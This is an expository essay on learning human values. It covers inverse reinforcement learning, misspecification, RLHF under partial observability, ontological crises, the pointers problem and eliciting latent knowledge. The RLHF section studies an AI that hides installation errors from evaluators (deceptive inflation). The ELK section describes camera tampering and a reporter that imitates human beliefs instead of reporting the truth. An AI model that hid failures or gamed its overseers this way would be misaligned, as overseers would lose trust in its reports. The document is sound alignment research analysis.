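A machine that has identified the person it is meant to serve still has to work out what she values. Her behaviour depends on her values, but also on her beliefs and how well she acts on both. Suppose a woman says she wants to quit smoking but buys a packet of cigarettes every morning. She may want to quit but give in to cravings, or she may want to smoke and say otherwise because that is what her family hopes to hear. An assistant should keep cigarettes away from her in the first case and leave her alone in the second.

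Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), the standard formal version of this task, infers a reward function that would explain observed behaviour. Most IRL methods assume that people choose the best available action, apart from random mistakes. Some of the strongest objections to value learning concern what happens when that assumption is wrong or missing.

### One pattern of behaviour, many explanations

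Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person with two components. Her reward function *R* gives every action in every situation a number between −1 and 1. Her planner *p* is the rule that turns those values into behaviour, and it contains all her skill, biases and lapses. Together they produce her policy π, which specifies what she does in each situation:

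$$p(R) = \pi$$

To make the observer's job as easy as possible, Armstrong and Mindermann then assume that it already knows π and the environment perfectly, so it can predict what she would do even in situations that never arise. It would learn nothing from watching her for longer, or from asking her what she wants, since her answers are part of her behaviour. Its only remaining task is to divide π into a planner and a reward function.

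Any reward function fits the policy π, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward function and outputs π. The table shows four ways to explain why the smoker tells people who ask that she wants to quit, but buys cigarettes when she passes the shop.

| Explanation | Planner | Reward function | What an assistant should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensible | Pursues her values except during a craving | Quitting is good | Keep cigarettes out of reach |
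| Rational | Always takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever she in fact does, 0 for anything else | Let her go on buying cigarettes and saying she wants to quit |
| Indifferent | Produces her usual behaviour whatever the rewards are | 0 for everything | Anything, since no outcome is better than another |
| Reversed | Always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever she in fact does, 0 for anything else | Stop her from doing either |

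All four predict the same behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann use Everitt and colleagues' impossibility theorem for corrupted rewards to show that an assistant cannot guarantee low regret without further assumptions.

In science, this kind of tie is usually harmless. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, an essay that builds on the Occam's razor paper, gives the example of general relativity and a rival theory that makes identical predictions, so physicists could use either. With preferences, the choice matters as soon as someone acts on it. Two explanations of the smoker can agree about everything she will ever do and still lead an assistant to do opposite things.

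### Why simpler explanations don't help

The last three explanations look contrived, but they are very simple by Armstrong and Mindermann's measure, which is the length of the shortest program that outputs both the planner and the reward function. Scientists normally reject contrived explanations in favour of simpler ones, but by this measure that preference would not rule these three out.

One short instruction, "apply the planner to the reward function", recovers the smoker's policy π from any pair that fits her, so no such pair can be much shorter than π. The three contrived pairs are barely longer than π, because each consists of π and a few simple instructions. Suppose π takes 1,000 bits to describe, and the instructions for recovering π or for building a contrived pair take at most 20. Then every pair that fits needs at least 980 bits and each contrived pair needs at most 1,020, so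 all three are within 40 bits of the shortest possible.

Reversing a pair also costs almost nothing. Let −*p* be the planner that does with any reward function what *p* does with its negative. Then

$$(-p)(-R) = p(R) = \pi$$

Another explanation of the smoker is therefore only a few bits longer or shorter than the sensible one. In it, she wants to smoke, but her planner works against that wish except during a craving.

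These results hold for programming languages whose basic instructions are short. Someone could invent a language in which the single character "0" stands for the sensible pair, but they would have to know the sensible pair first.

The remaining step is to show that the sensible pair is more complex than the contrived ones. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it is, but label this a conjecture because nobody has a formal definition of "sensible". Their main reason is that the sensible pair has to include a lot of information about human error. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A planner has to model such details correctly and also label them as mistakes.

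The behaviour doesn't fully determine the labels. American and Indian subjects explained the same actions in systematically different ways. People disagree about the rational choice in the Allais paradox, a puzzle about gambles, and some change their minds after hearing an argument. Even the order of survey questions can change the values people report.

If the conjecture is false, simplicity might rule out the contrived explanations, but it would not rule out the reversed twin, which is as complex as the sensible pair. Other measures of complexity don't help much either. Armstrong and Mindermann show that the problem remains if the measure also counts running time, although for two of the contrived pairs this requires the planner to read the program that computes the rewards. Requiring the planner and reward function to be about equally complex would exclude the three contrived pairs in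 the table but admit mixtures, such as a smoker who is indifferent in half of all situations and perfectly rational in the other half.

### Assumptions that could break the tie

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer needs normative assumptions, which are assumptions about values or planners that it cannot deduce from observation alone. For the smoker, it might assume that what people say calmly about their goals is better evidence than what they do during a craving. This assumption favours the sensible explanation over the reversed one, but it would mislead the observer about someone who doesn't want to quit and says she does only to please her family.

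IRL methods already make such assumptions, usually that mistakes are random, so good actions are more likely than bad ones. A system that assumes this will treat the smoker's daily purchase as strong evidence that she wants cigarettes, because a random slip would not happen every morning. Armstrong and Mindermann consider this assumption too strong, but they see promise in methods that start by assuming random mistakes and then adjust the planner to fit systematic ones.

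Kosoy's measure of agency, which compares a program's success at a goal with that of random policies, also relies in effect on a normative assumption that people are better than chance at getting what they want. A person with the reversed goal would be doing worse than almost any random policy, so that goal gets a score near zero. The assumption gives no reason to reject the rational explanation, in which the smoker gets exactly what she wants every day.

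Armstrong and Mindermann don't think the problem is hopeless. People constantly judge each other's preferences and lapses, and they often agree. Since people face the same ambiguity as machines, they must share assumptions that they did not get from observation. Machines might be able to use these assumptions too, although agreement among people doesn't prove them right.

One reply is that the observer may know how people's minds work as well as how they behave, and two explanations of the same behaviour can imply different things about the mechanism. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with a poker game. Alice holds a full house, which beats anything Bob could have except four tens. Bob has been playing very confidently, and Alice calls. She wants either to win the money or to flatter Bob by letting him win, and in this hand the two goals are exact opposites.

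If she wants money, she may have estimated her chances from the cards and called because they were above 50%. If she wants Bob to win, she may have judged from his confidence that he has the tens, and called because her chances were below 50%. Her action is the same in both cases, but someone who could read the algorithm behind it could tell which goal she had.

That works only if the reader knows what the parts of the algorithm stand for. Nobody has labelled the variables in Alice's brain "chance of winning" or "Bob's manner". We could watch her play hands where she knows Bob's cards, but Armstrong and Mindermann point out that interpreting those hands would again require normative assumptions.

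Knowledge of how brains evolved might also help. Some researchers try to explain biases as efficient uses of limited computing power in an ancestral environment. Such explanations could indicate which planners are likely. Armstrong and Mindermann answer that this approach seems extremely difficult in practice, and that it assumes human goals are roughly the same as evolution's, which they say is certainly not the case.

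The structural reply is partly right. Facts about the brain can rule out many planners, including one that ignores rewards entirely, but they are less useful for ruling out the reversed twin. Suppose part of the smoker's brain ranks her options and she takes the top one. An observer could say that the options are ranked by how much she likes them, or that they are ranked by how much she dislikes them and she picks the worst. The mechanism is the same in both cases, so someone has to assume that the top option is the one she likes most. However, that one assumption could apply to everybody, which is far less to assume than something separate for every habit of every person.

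The choice of explanation also determines what counts as manipulation. Suppose an AI drugs the smoker so that she pursues some new goal. She may still be rational and now value something else, or her values may be the same and the AI may have overridden her planner. Both explanations fit her behaviour before and after the drug. Armstrong and Mindermann propose that an AI overrides a person's reward function when it puts them in a situation where their policy earns far less of that reward than the best possible policy would.

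The paper admits that this definition has no natural default. An AI that merely fails to make the smoker perfectly rational also leaves her with high regret, so it too counts as overriding her. If she does want to quit, an AI that maximises her reward function has a reason to take control of her behaviour, because she pursues that goal badly herself.

### Which errors in the model of a person matter

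Designers can write a normative assumption down as a behavioural model, a formula that predicts behaviour from a reward function. The formula will be wrong in places, and how much this matters depends on the kind of error. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) showed this for the three most common behavioural models.

The first model assumes that people always act optimally. The second, Boltzmann rationality, assumes that they choose better actions more often:

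$$P(a \mid s) \propto e^{\beta Q^*(s,a)}$$

Here *Q*\*(*s*, *a*) is the total reward the person can expect if she takes action *a* in state *s* and acts optimally afterwards, and β measures how reliably she picks the better action. In the third model, maximal causal entropy, people maximise reward plus a bonus for acting unpredictably.

A system that assumes the wrong value of β will still rank all possible policies correctly. Suppose the smoker takes the bus rather than walking 73% of the time. If β is 1, the bus is worth 1 unit more to her than walking. A system that assumes β is 2 will infer a difference of 0.5, but it will also halve every other difference, so the ranking stays the same. The same is true of a wrong weight on the bonus in the third model.

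Skalse and Abate also use a weaker test, in which the inferred reward function need only have the same best policies as the true one. The Boltzmann model passes it for anyone who takes every action at least occasionally and the best ones most often. The smoker fails this condition if she really wants to quit, because outside the shop she usually takes the worse action. The optimality model fails both tests under any error.

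Errors in the discount factor or the transition function are more dangerous. The discount factor γ sets how much a reward one step later counts compared with a reward now, and the transition function gives the probability that each action leads to each result. In their 2022 paper, Skalse and Abate proved that a system has to get both exactly right to guarantee the same best policies, but they presumed that nearly correct values would give nearly correct results. Their 2024 paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, found no such guarantee. It measures the distance between reward functions on a scale from 0, where both rank all policies the same way, to 1. An arbitrarily small error in either quantity can leave the inferred reward function about 0.5 away from the true one, which means the two are close to unrelated.

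This can happen with the discount factor, γ. Suppose a reward function gains two terms: a bonus of 990 for entering a certain room, and a penalty of 1,000 one step after each step spent there. If γ is 0.99, the penalty is discounted to 990 for someone who leaves at once, so the terms cancel and behaviour does not change. A system that assumes 0.99 cannot determine whether the terms belong in the person's reward function and may include them. But if her real γ is 0.98, the penalty is discounted to 980. A machine that plans for her with the inferred rewards and her real γ will calculate a net gain of 10 from visiting the room, and may neglect things she values at 1.

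An error in the transition function can cause the same problem. Suppose a system assumes that nicotine gum stops a craving half the time. A reward function that gives 1,000 when the gum works and −1,000 when it doesn't would then average zero, so the system couldn't use her behaviour to rule out that function. If the real chance is 51%, the average is 20. The system needs the probabilities she uses when planning, so it needs a precise model of her beliefs to infer her values.

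Small errors in the record of her behaviour can be even worse. Under the Boltzmann model with β = 1, someone who prefers tea to coffee by 0.01 chooses tea 50.25% of the time, and someone with the opposite preference chooses tea 49.75% of the time. An error of half a percentage point reverses the inferred preference. Skalse and Abate prove that every continuous behavioural model has this weakness, and that the distance can come arbitrarily close to 1.

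The distance measure ignores scale, so it counts a reversed preference as a total failure even if the preference is very weak. Nearly random behaviour alone doesn't show whether someone has weak preferences or cares a lot and chooses badly, which is a reason to be this strict even though it may seem excessive for tea.

All three results show that errors can ruin the inference in the worst case, but they don't estimate how often this would happen with real people. Skalse and Abate suggest that designers might avoid the worst cases by restricting which reward functions the system considers, for example by excluding ones with enormous terms that cancel. The true reward function would still have to be among those considered, which is the realizability assumption again. Even the discount factor is hard to get right in practice, because studies that estimate how people discount the future have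 produced a fairly wide range of figures.

### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

People's beliefs cause a different problem when a system is trained on their judgements, because the system can affect what they believe. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way to train chatbots, people compare examples of the system's behaviour. The system infers a reward function from their choices and learns to maximise it. The standard method assumes that the evaluators saw everything that mattered.

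In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) drop that assumption. Their evaluator sees only an observation, such as a log file, and forms a belief about what happened. She then judges the behaviour by its average value under that belief. Let *J*(π) be the true average value of a policy π, and *J*<sub>obs</sub>(π) its average value as it appears to her. If the standard method has unlimited comparisons and what happened fully determines what she sees, it finds the policy with the highest *J*<sub>obs</sub>.

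She can rate an outcome too high or too low. If *E*<sup>+</sup> is her average overestimate under a policy and *E*<sup>−</sup> her average underestimate, then

$$J_{\text{obs}}(\pi) = J(\pi) + E^+(\pi) - E^-(\pi)$$

Compared with a reference policy, a policy shows deceptive inflation if it makes the human evaluator overestimate its performance more and looks better to her. It shows overjustification if it makes her underestimate its performance less but actually performs worse. Lang and colleagues compare overjustification to a PhD student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving how hard he worked, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

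Suppose training finds a policy that looks best but isn't, and the truly best policy looks worse. The policy from training has a lower *J* and a higher *J*<sub>obs</sub> than the truly best one, so its *E*<sup>+</sup> − *E*<sup>−</sup> must be higher. Lang and colleagues prove that it must therefore have higher overestimates, which is deceptive inflation, lower underestimates, which is overjustification, or both. Neither definition requires the system to intend anything.

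In the paper's main example, an AI has installed one piece of software, worth 1, and can try to install another. If the second installation succeeds, the total is 11. If it fails, the total is −4, or −5 if the AI also suppresses the error message. The evaluator reads only the log. If the log shows only the first installation, she can't tell whether the AI stopped there or hid a failed second installation.

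In the first version, the second installation succeeds 50% of the time, and an evaluator who sees the ambiguous log gives a 50% chance that the AI hid a failure. In the second, the installation succeeds 10% of the time, and she gives a 90% chance that the AI hid a failure.

| What the AI does next | True value, first version | Apparent value, first version | True value, second version | Apparent value, second version |
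|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| Installs and logs any error | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Installs and hides any error | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.86 |

In the first version, training selects the AI that hides errors, a failure called deceptive inflation. The evaluator values the ambiguous log at −2, halfway between 1 and −5, so a hidden failure looks better to her than an open one. In the second version, the AI should stop, but the evaluator is now so suspicious that stopping looks terrible to her. Training therefore selects an AI that attempts an installation that will probably fail and leaves the errors visible, which is called overjustification. Making evaluators more suspicious can thus replace one failure with the other.

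Training can do better when it takes the evaluator's beliefs into account. Lang and colleagues tested this with simulated evaluators in four cases, including the two in the table, and it found the best policy in three of them. The exception was the first version above, where the AI kept hiding errors. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the AI was suppressing errors, so the feedback reveals only the average value of those two outcomes. A reward function that rates success with errors suppressed far above success without suppression fits the feedback as well as the true one. Lang and colleagues attribute the good result in the second version to luck, because their theory predicts a similar ambiguity there.

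They prove that when the feedback leaves no such ambiguity, a sufficiently small error in the system's account of the evaluator's beliefs causes only a proportionally small error in the inferred values. This result is much more encouraging than those on discount factors. But it requires specifying what the evaluator believes about the whole course of events, and people do not form such detailed beliefs in complex settings.

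### Modelling what the evaluator believed

A follow-up paper, *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025), tries to make the specification more realistic by assuming that people think in terms of features, such as whether a robot grasped a ball. In a 2017 experiment, evaluators watching a video sometimes approved of a simulated robot hand that was only in front of the ball, because they thought the hand was holding it. If the system has an accurate model of the evaluators' beliefs, it can attribute their approval to grasping the ball and learn to do that.

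Let λ<sub>ω</sub> be the degree to which feature ω was really present, ε<sub>ω</sub> the degree to which the evaluator believed it was, and *R*(ω) how much she values it. The true value and her feedback are then

$$G = \sum_\omega \lambda_\omega R(\omega) \qquad G_{\text{feedback}} = \sum_\omega \varepsilon_\omega R(\omega)$$

The system knows her feedback and, by assumption, both sets of feature strengths. It has to solve for *R*, or at least for *G*.

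Suppose there are two features, "the software works" and "the AI hid an error". After a log with a success message, the evaluator is sure that the software works and that no error is hidden, so she gives a score of 10. After a log with no message, she thinks the software doesn't work and that there is a 50% chance of a hidden error, so she gives −3. The system can infer that she values working software at 10 and a hidden error at −6. It can then score a hidden error correctly, although she has never knowingly seen one.

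If she had never suspected a hidden error, her feedback would contain no information about how bad it is. Lang and Forré prove more generally that the feedback determines the true values whenever the real features of everything that could happen are weighted sums of the features she believed she saw. Her beliefs can be wrong in every case, as long as they vary enough and the system knows what they were.

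Nobody has a complete list of the features people use, but Lang and Forré show that the system can use a different belief model if that model can represent every combination of values and feedback that the true one can, and leaves no ambiguity of its own. They suggest building such models from large AI models trained on broad data. The paper is theoretical, and they describe this proposal as preliminary.

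Both papers separate values from false beliefs by assuming that the evaluator makes no other systematic mistakes, so that, given her beliefs, her feedback reflects her values with at most random noise. This is a normative assumption about her planner, and it would fail if she approved of things she didn't want, just as the smoker may not want what she buys.

### What capable behaviour reveals

If value learning requires knowing what people believe, it would help to infer their beliefs from their actions. *General agents contain world models* (Richens et al., 2025) proves that any artificial agent that is good enough at a wide enough range of goals must have learned a model of its environment, and gives an algorithm for recovering such a model from the agent's actions.

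Nayebi (2026), in *Towards a Science of Capable Autonomous Agents & Provable Safety*, gives conditions under which an observer can estimate the probability that each action leads to each result. The agent must see the whole state of its environment and not act randomly. For every goal in a rich family of multi-step tasks, its chance of success must also be at least a certain fraction of the best achievable.

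Nayebi explains his version of the result by treating choices as bets. Suppose an action produces a certain outcome 80% of the time, and the agent has to bet on whether it will. An agent that always achieves at least 90% of the best possible success rate needs to win at least 72% of the time, so it has to bet "yes", because "no" would win only 20% of the time. Enough choices of this kind reveal what the agent predicts.

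The range of tasks matters because, as Nayebi shows, an agent can succeed at one-step goals without a world-model. A thermostat, for example, can control the temperature by reacting to the current reading. Nayebi also extends the theorem to agents that see only part of their environment and do well on average rather than on every task. Such agents must retain the information that affects which bet is better. An observer may still be unable to recover the environment's hidden workings, because different hidden processes can produce the same observations. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) addresses the same extension.

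People don't meet the conditions of the original theorem, because nobody is reliably competent at every goal in a wide range. Nayebi's version fits people better. Someone who gets around her city well probably has a good model of its streets, and her choices of route would reveal much of it. Her choices would reveal less about her beliefs in areas where she does badly, such as judging the long-term effects of smoking. Those are the areas where an assistant most needs to tell a false belief from an unusual preference.

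The theorem also assumes the agent's goals are known, since an experimenter assigns each task and checks whether the agent succeeds. The smoker's goal is unknown, so an observer cannot tell whether buying cigarettes is a success or a failure without first assuming what she wants. Even a very good estimate of her world-model would not be enough to identify her planner, because the sensible explanation and its reverse can share the same beliefs. Because the recovered model is an estimate, Skalse and Abate's results on small errors in the transition function still apply.

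While Richens and colleagues infer a world-model from an agent's competence, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, assume that a world-model guides the agent's behaviour. They ask how well an observer can predict what the agent will do in an environment where nobody has seen it act. They derive bounds on its behaviour there, which they present as a theoretical limit on prediction from behaviour alone.

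The assumption that a world-model guides human behaviour is reasonable for someone planning a journey, but doubtful for a smoker who lights a cigarette out of habit. Where the assumption holds, an observer who has watched the smoker only at home may be able to predict no more than a range of things she would do after moving to a city where cigarettes cost three times as much. More observations could narrow that range, but they would not remove the ambiguity that Armstrong and Mindermann describe, which remains even for an observer who can predict everything she does.

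## Values defined in a mistaken model of the world

A person's values can refer to things that do not exist. In that case, an assistant that correctly works out what the person wants may find nothing in its own world-model that matches it.

An agent faces an ontological crisis when its improved world-model leaves out something its goal refers to. Until the agent decides what the goal means in the new model, it cannot use the goal to evaluate its plans.

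De Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011) gives a simple case. An agent that knows only classical physics wants to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which it understands as the movement of atoms. It then adopts a quantum model in which atoms are not fundamental and may not appear at all.

An agent avoids the crisis if its goal is defined only in terms of its own inputs, as AIXI's is, because those inputs stay the same when its model changes. But its designers care about the world, so de Blanc wants the agent to keep its goal about the world and translate it into the new model.

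### Translating a goal into a new model

The programmers start by writing a utility function *U* for an old model that they understand. De Blanc then constructs a map φ from the new model back to the old one. For each new state *s*, φ gives a probability to every old state *t*. The new state's utility is the average of the old utilities, weighted by those probabilities:

$$U_{\text{new}}(s) = \sum_t \phi(t \mid s)\, U(t)$$

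Suppose a heating system's old model has two states, warm (utility 1) and cold (utility 0), and its new model has hot, mild and freezing states. The map from new states to old ones sends hot to warm, freezing to cold, and mild to warm with probability 0.6 and otherwise to cold. Hot then has utility 1, mild 0.6 and freezing 0. The system prefers a mild room to an even chance of hot or freezing, which has an expected utility of 0.5, but it would prefer a 70% chance of hot and a 30% chance of freezing to the mild room.

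The figure of 0.6 comes from requiring the two models to make the same predictions. Suppose that in the old model a lamp is always lit when the room is warm and never when it is cold. In the new model, the lamp is lit 60% of the time when the room is mild. If "mild" is treated as a 60% chance of "warm", the old model also predicts that the lamp is lit 60% of the time.

De Blanc applies this requirement to the effects of actions as well as to observations. He also uses a second map from old states to new ones, which he writes φ<sup>−1</sup> although it need not be an exact inverse. To predict what an action will do, the agent could translate its current state into the old model, make the prediction there, and translate the result back. With good maps, this detour is almost as accurate as predicting in the new model directly, and a detour from the old model through the new one works too. De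 Blanc therefore looks for the two maps that minimise

$$\sum_x \left[ D(T_1^x \,\|\, \phi^{-1} T_0^x \phi) + D(T_0^x \,\|\, \phi\, T_1^x \phi^{-1}) \right] + D(A_1 \,\|\, A_0 \phi) + D(A_0 \,\|\, A_1 \phi^{-1})$$

The subscript 0 marks the old model and 1 the new one. *T*<sup>x</sup> gives the probability of each next state after action *x*, and *A* gives the probability of each observation in each state. *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much extra surprise the second set of predictions causes if the first set is correct.

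This calculation uses neither the names of the states nor the reason for the goal. Someone who heats a room to stop the pipes bursting would value "mild" at 1, and someone who grows tropical plants there might value it at 0. The old utility function suits both of them, because the old model had no state in which their purposes conflicted. The 0.6 describes how the lamp behaves and is not evidence of which purpose the owner had.

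De Blanc tested the method on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four locations. It can move left or right, and can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five locations.

A computer search that improved random maps step by step found several local optima. The best solution from ten runs matched each end of the new corridor to the same end of the old one, and split the middle location about evenly between the two old inner locations. The translated utility was 1 at the right end and 0 everywhere else. De Blanc considers this the intuitive answer, although he allows that, at a stretch, the agent might stand one step short of the end because the corridor is longer than it expected.

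This is an easy test, because the agent can see when it has reached its goal. Suppose the goal had been to stand in the second location from the left, which looks just like the third. The same map would then give 1 to the new second location and about 0.5 to the middle one. It is much less clear that standing in the middle should count as half a success.

De Blanc calls the method ad hoc. It applies only to models with a finite number of states, and it requires too much computation for large ones. He leaves open what to do when the agent's sensors or motors change, when the models divide time differently, or when they are continuous. He also suggests studying how people reinterpret their own values after such discoveries, since an agent meant to serve human values might need to reinterpret them in the same way.

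### The pointers problem

In *The Pointers Problem* (2020), Wentworth asks how an AI with one world-model could serve a person whose values are defined in another. He sets aside the difficulties of locating the person and allowing for her mistakes. His person is perfectly rational, has a definite utility function *u*, and chooses the action *a* with the highest

$$\mathbb{E}\left[u(X) \mid do(a)\right]$$

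where *X* stands for all the variables in her model of what causes what, and *do*(*a*) means that she takes the action. Most of these variables are latent. She sees light and hears sound, and from them she infers trees, cars and other people's happiness. Her values concern the things she infers.

She wants those things to be true, not merely to seem true to her. If she wants her friends to be happy, she doesn't get what she wants when unhappy friends convincingly pretend to be happy. But the formula contains only her estimate of *u*(*X*). For the estimate to be right or wrong, the variables in *X* need true values, and a variable in a mistaken model may not have one.

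If an AI plans with a person's mistaken model of the world, it will make bad predictions, but if it plans with its own model, the inputs to her utility function may be undefined. Wentworth's pointers problem is to specify which features of the world, or of another world-model, correspond to the latent variables in her model, and what "correspond" means.

Even reading a person's brain might not supply the missing values. An embedded agent is too small to store a complete model of the world, but it can store rules for working out parts of the model as needed. It can also compare actions without calculating its total utility. If a person's utility is a sum over millions of people and an action affects only one of them, she needs to consider only that person's term. So she can care about people she has never thought about, and her brain may contain no estimate of how they are doing.

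### Unseen atrocities, ghosts and strangers

Suppose an AI shows a woman pictures of possible worlds and asks her to rank them. In some of the worlds, a genocide is taking place in a distant country. She ranks a world low if the pictures include news reports of mass graves, but otherwise she doesn't notice the genocide. The AI may conclude that she wants mass killings to stay out of the news.

The AI could instead describe its possible actions and ask her to rank them. Wentworth objects that she can't work out all their consequences, that her model may predict them wrongly, and that some actions may not fit into her model at all. For example, someone in a premodern society might have had no way to think about genetic engineering.

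Lang and colleagues studied evaluators who saw only a log file and had a similar problem. In that work, however, each outcome had a true value that the evaluators failed to see. Wentworth points out that calling the ranking of the worlds a mistake assumes that *u*(*X*) has a true value. That assumption is reasonable for a massacre, which her model and the AI's can both represent.

The assumption fails for someone who wants ghosts to be happy. Her wish is about the ghosts themselves, not just her beliefs about them, so if there are no ghosts, it refers to nothing in the world. One solution is to read the wish as applying only if ghosts exist, which lets the AI ignore it if they don't. This works if ghosts are a small part of her life. But if she believes that most of her duties matter because they please her dead ancestors, reading all of those duties as conditional would leave her with hardly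 any values. Her utility function doesn't determine whether the AI should keep the duties even though there are no ancestors to please, or look for something else that the duties achieve, such as holding the family together.

A person's choices cannot reveal whether she cares about people those choices don't affect. Suppose she can visit a friend, which is worth 5 to her, or stay at home, which is worth 3. A stranger in another country, whom she will never meet, has a happiness of 10 whatever she does. If she values the stranger's happiness as much as her own interests, the options are worth 15 and 13. If she is indifferent to it, they are worth 5 and 3. If she wants the stranger to suffer, they are worth −5 and −7. She visits her friend in every case, but an AI that can affect the stranger needs to know which case is true.

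Hypothetical choices would settle that question, since she would show what she wanted if she could press a button that helped the stranger. They are less useful for telling whether she cares about the world or about the evidence she gets from it. Let *z* be the latent variables and *o* her observations. From her utility function we can construct another that doesn't mention *z*:

$$u'(o, a) = \sum_z P(z \mid o, a)\, u(o, a, z)$$

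Every action has the same expected value under *u*′ as under *u*, so a person with either function makes the same choices. Suppose she values her sister's happiness at 1. On the phone, a cheerful voice means a 90% chance that her sister is happy, and a flat voice means a 20% chance. Someone who valued hearing the voice itself, at 0.9 if cheerful and 0.2 if flat, would act the same way.

If her model included ways of faking the voice, *u*′ would score those actions lower, because her sister would probably be no happier. The two functions give different scores to actions that her model leaves out. An AI that can imitate her sister's voice perfectly might have such an action available, and taking it would satisfy *u*′.

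Here the observer cannot tell what a person values, even knowing that her planner is perfect. This differs from the ambiguity Armstrong and Mindermann found, since they showed that an observer cannot separate a person's values from her planner.

### One agent that learns, or two agents that differ

In a review of *The Pointers Problem*, Kosoy called the question important but not especially novel. She considered it very similar to de Blanc's, except that he used a different kind of model and focused on a single agent that changes its ontology. She thought the main omission was that people learn. In her view, a person has a prior over many world-models rather than one fixed model, so their values must already apply to worlds they don't currently believe in.

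Kosoy sketched how that could work. The agent keeps one coarse model forever. This model contains the states that the rewards refer to but only partly specifies how they change, so many possible worlds fit it. Each of the agent's hypotheses is a more detailed version of the coarse model, with a rule ι that assigns every detailed state to a coarse one. The reward for a detailed state *s* is *r*(ι(*s*)), where *r* gives the reward for each coarse state.

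This resembles de Blanc's translation, except that the map is part of each hypothesis from the start. In the heating example, one hypothesis maps a mild room to warm and another maps it to cold. An agent that gives the first a probability of 0.6 again values a mild room at 0.6. But if the two hypotheses predict the same observations, the agent can never learn which is right. Kosoy left open what guarantees a learner can have in such cases. The fixed model also has a drawback, because if it requires ghosts, every hypothesis must contain something that counts as one.

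Kosoy agrees with Demski that an AI serving someone else should use that person's prior as well as her utility function. Otherwise, running the AI might not be rational from her point of view. But an AI with the same prior seems unable to do better than a person who already acts almost optimally. Kosoy answers that the AI has different ways to observe and act, including access to a computer, which in effect lets it consider more hypotheses.

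The two problems are mathematically similar, but having two agents makes a practical difference. De Blanc's agent has access to both models and the utility function, but an AI has to infer the person's model from her behaviour or from the physical workings of her brain. De Blanc also assumes that both models share the same sensors and actions, which is not true of a person and a machine.

An agent that changes its own ontology has accepted the new model, but a person may never have accepted the AI's model and might reject it if she understood it. A translation that preserves every prediction could therefore still produce plans that she has no reason to trust. But she can still answer questions, unlike an agent's discarded model. Wentworth later looked for conditions under which such a translation must exist, and *Natural Latents* (2025) proposes some.

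*The Specification Trap* (2025) argues that an AI's own work can make the vocabulary in which values were recorded obsolete. When millions of people write with AI, for example, the difference between human and machine authorship becomes an ethical question that nobody had in mind when the values were recorded. The paper claims that retraining on new preference data does not help, because people express the new preferences in the old concepts. That seems too strong in general, since people also revise their concepts and later data can reflect the revisions, but it is more convincing for the period before they do so.

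### Reporters that translate and reporters that imitate

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the nonprofit Alignment Research Center (ARC), studies a version of this problem in machine learning. It describes an imaginary AI that guards a diamond in a vault. A predictor takes video from a camera and a possible series of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. People judge the predicted videos, and the AI carries out the actions whose video looks best. Some of those actions might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera.

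The predictor has to represent the tampering somehow to predict the video correctly. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of training a system to report such facts. Christiano and colleagues add a reporter, a part of the network that reads the predictor's internal calculations and answers questions. They train it on cases simple enough that people can be sure of the answer, and hope it will also answer honestly in harder ones.

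Two very different reporters would do well in this training. A direct translator works out what the predictor's variables mean in human terms. For instance, if the predictor represents what is at each point in space, the translator finds the point with the diamond and checks whether it is inside the vault. A human simulator works out what a person who watched the predicted video would believe. The table shows how each would answer the question "Is the diamond in the vault?"

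| What happened | What people can see | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touched the diamond | A diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A thief took it in full view | An empty stand | No | No |
| A thief took it after tampering perfectly with the camera | A diamond | No | Yes |

Only the first two cases can appear in the training data with reliable labels, and the reporters give identical answers in both. If people sometimes label a case wrongly, training favours the simulator, because it copies the mistake.

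Christiano and colleagues look for a training method that works in the worst case. One side proposes a method, and the other tries to describe a situation in which it would fail. They first consider improving the training data. A person who operates the vault could tamper with it in ways that other people would miss, and then label the result correctly. But a reporter could match these labels by simulating a more careful person who checks for every trick that people could think of. Such a reporter would still miss tampering that relied on physics unknown to people.

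They next considered having AI assistants teach people more science, but training such assistants might take far more computing power than training the predictor. Finally, people could adopt whatever model predicts the videos best. But that model might contain no diamonds or robbers, which would give people an ontological crisis of their own.

Another approach is to penalise features that only the human simulator should have. The simulator must contain a whole model of human reasoning, so a penalty on complexity seems to favour the translator. But translation also becomes more complex as the predictor's model differs more from human concepts. If the predictor represents the world as quantum fields, finding the people in a room might take more code than simulating an observer.

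A penalty on computing time looks better, because the translator can reuse the predictor's work while the simulator has to reason from the video. The penalty fails if simulating human reasoning on the training cases takes fairly little computing time. Christiano and colleagues were more hopeful about this approach than their other attempts, because cleverly chosen training cases might make the simulator's task hard enough for the penalty to work.

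Later proposals met similar objections. One was to reward reporters whose answers vary more with the predictor's internal state. ARC's *ELK prize results* describes a reporter that defeats this proposal by using that state as a source of random numbers to pick a story consistent with the video.

ELK is narrower than the pointers problem. Christiano and colleagues count only unambiguous errors about concrete facts, such as the location of a diamond, so they assume that a correct translation exists and don't have to decide what an AI should do for someone who values ghosts. They were unsure whether finding the translation was 5% or 50% of ELK's remaining difficulty, and hoped for significant progress by the end of 2022.

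### Work on latent knowledge in 2026

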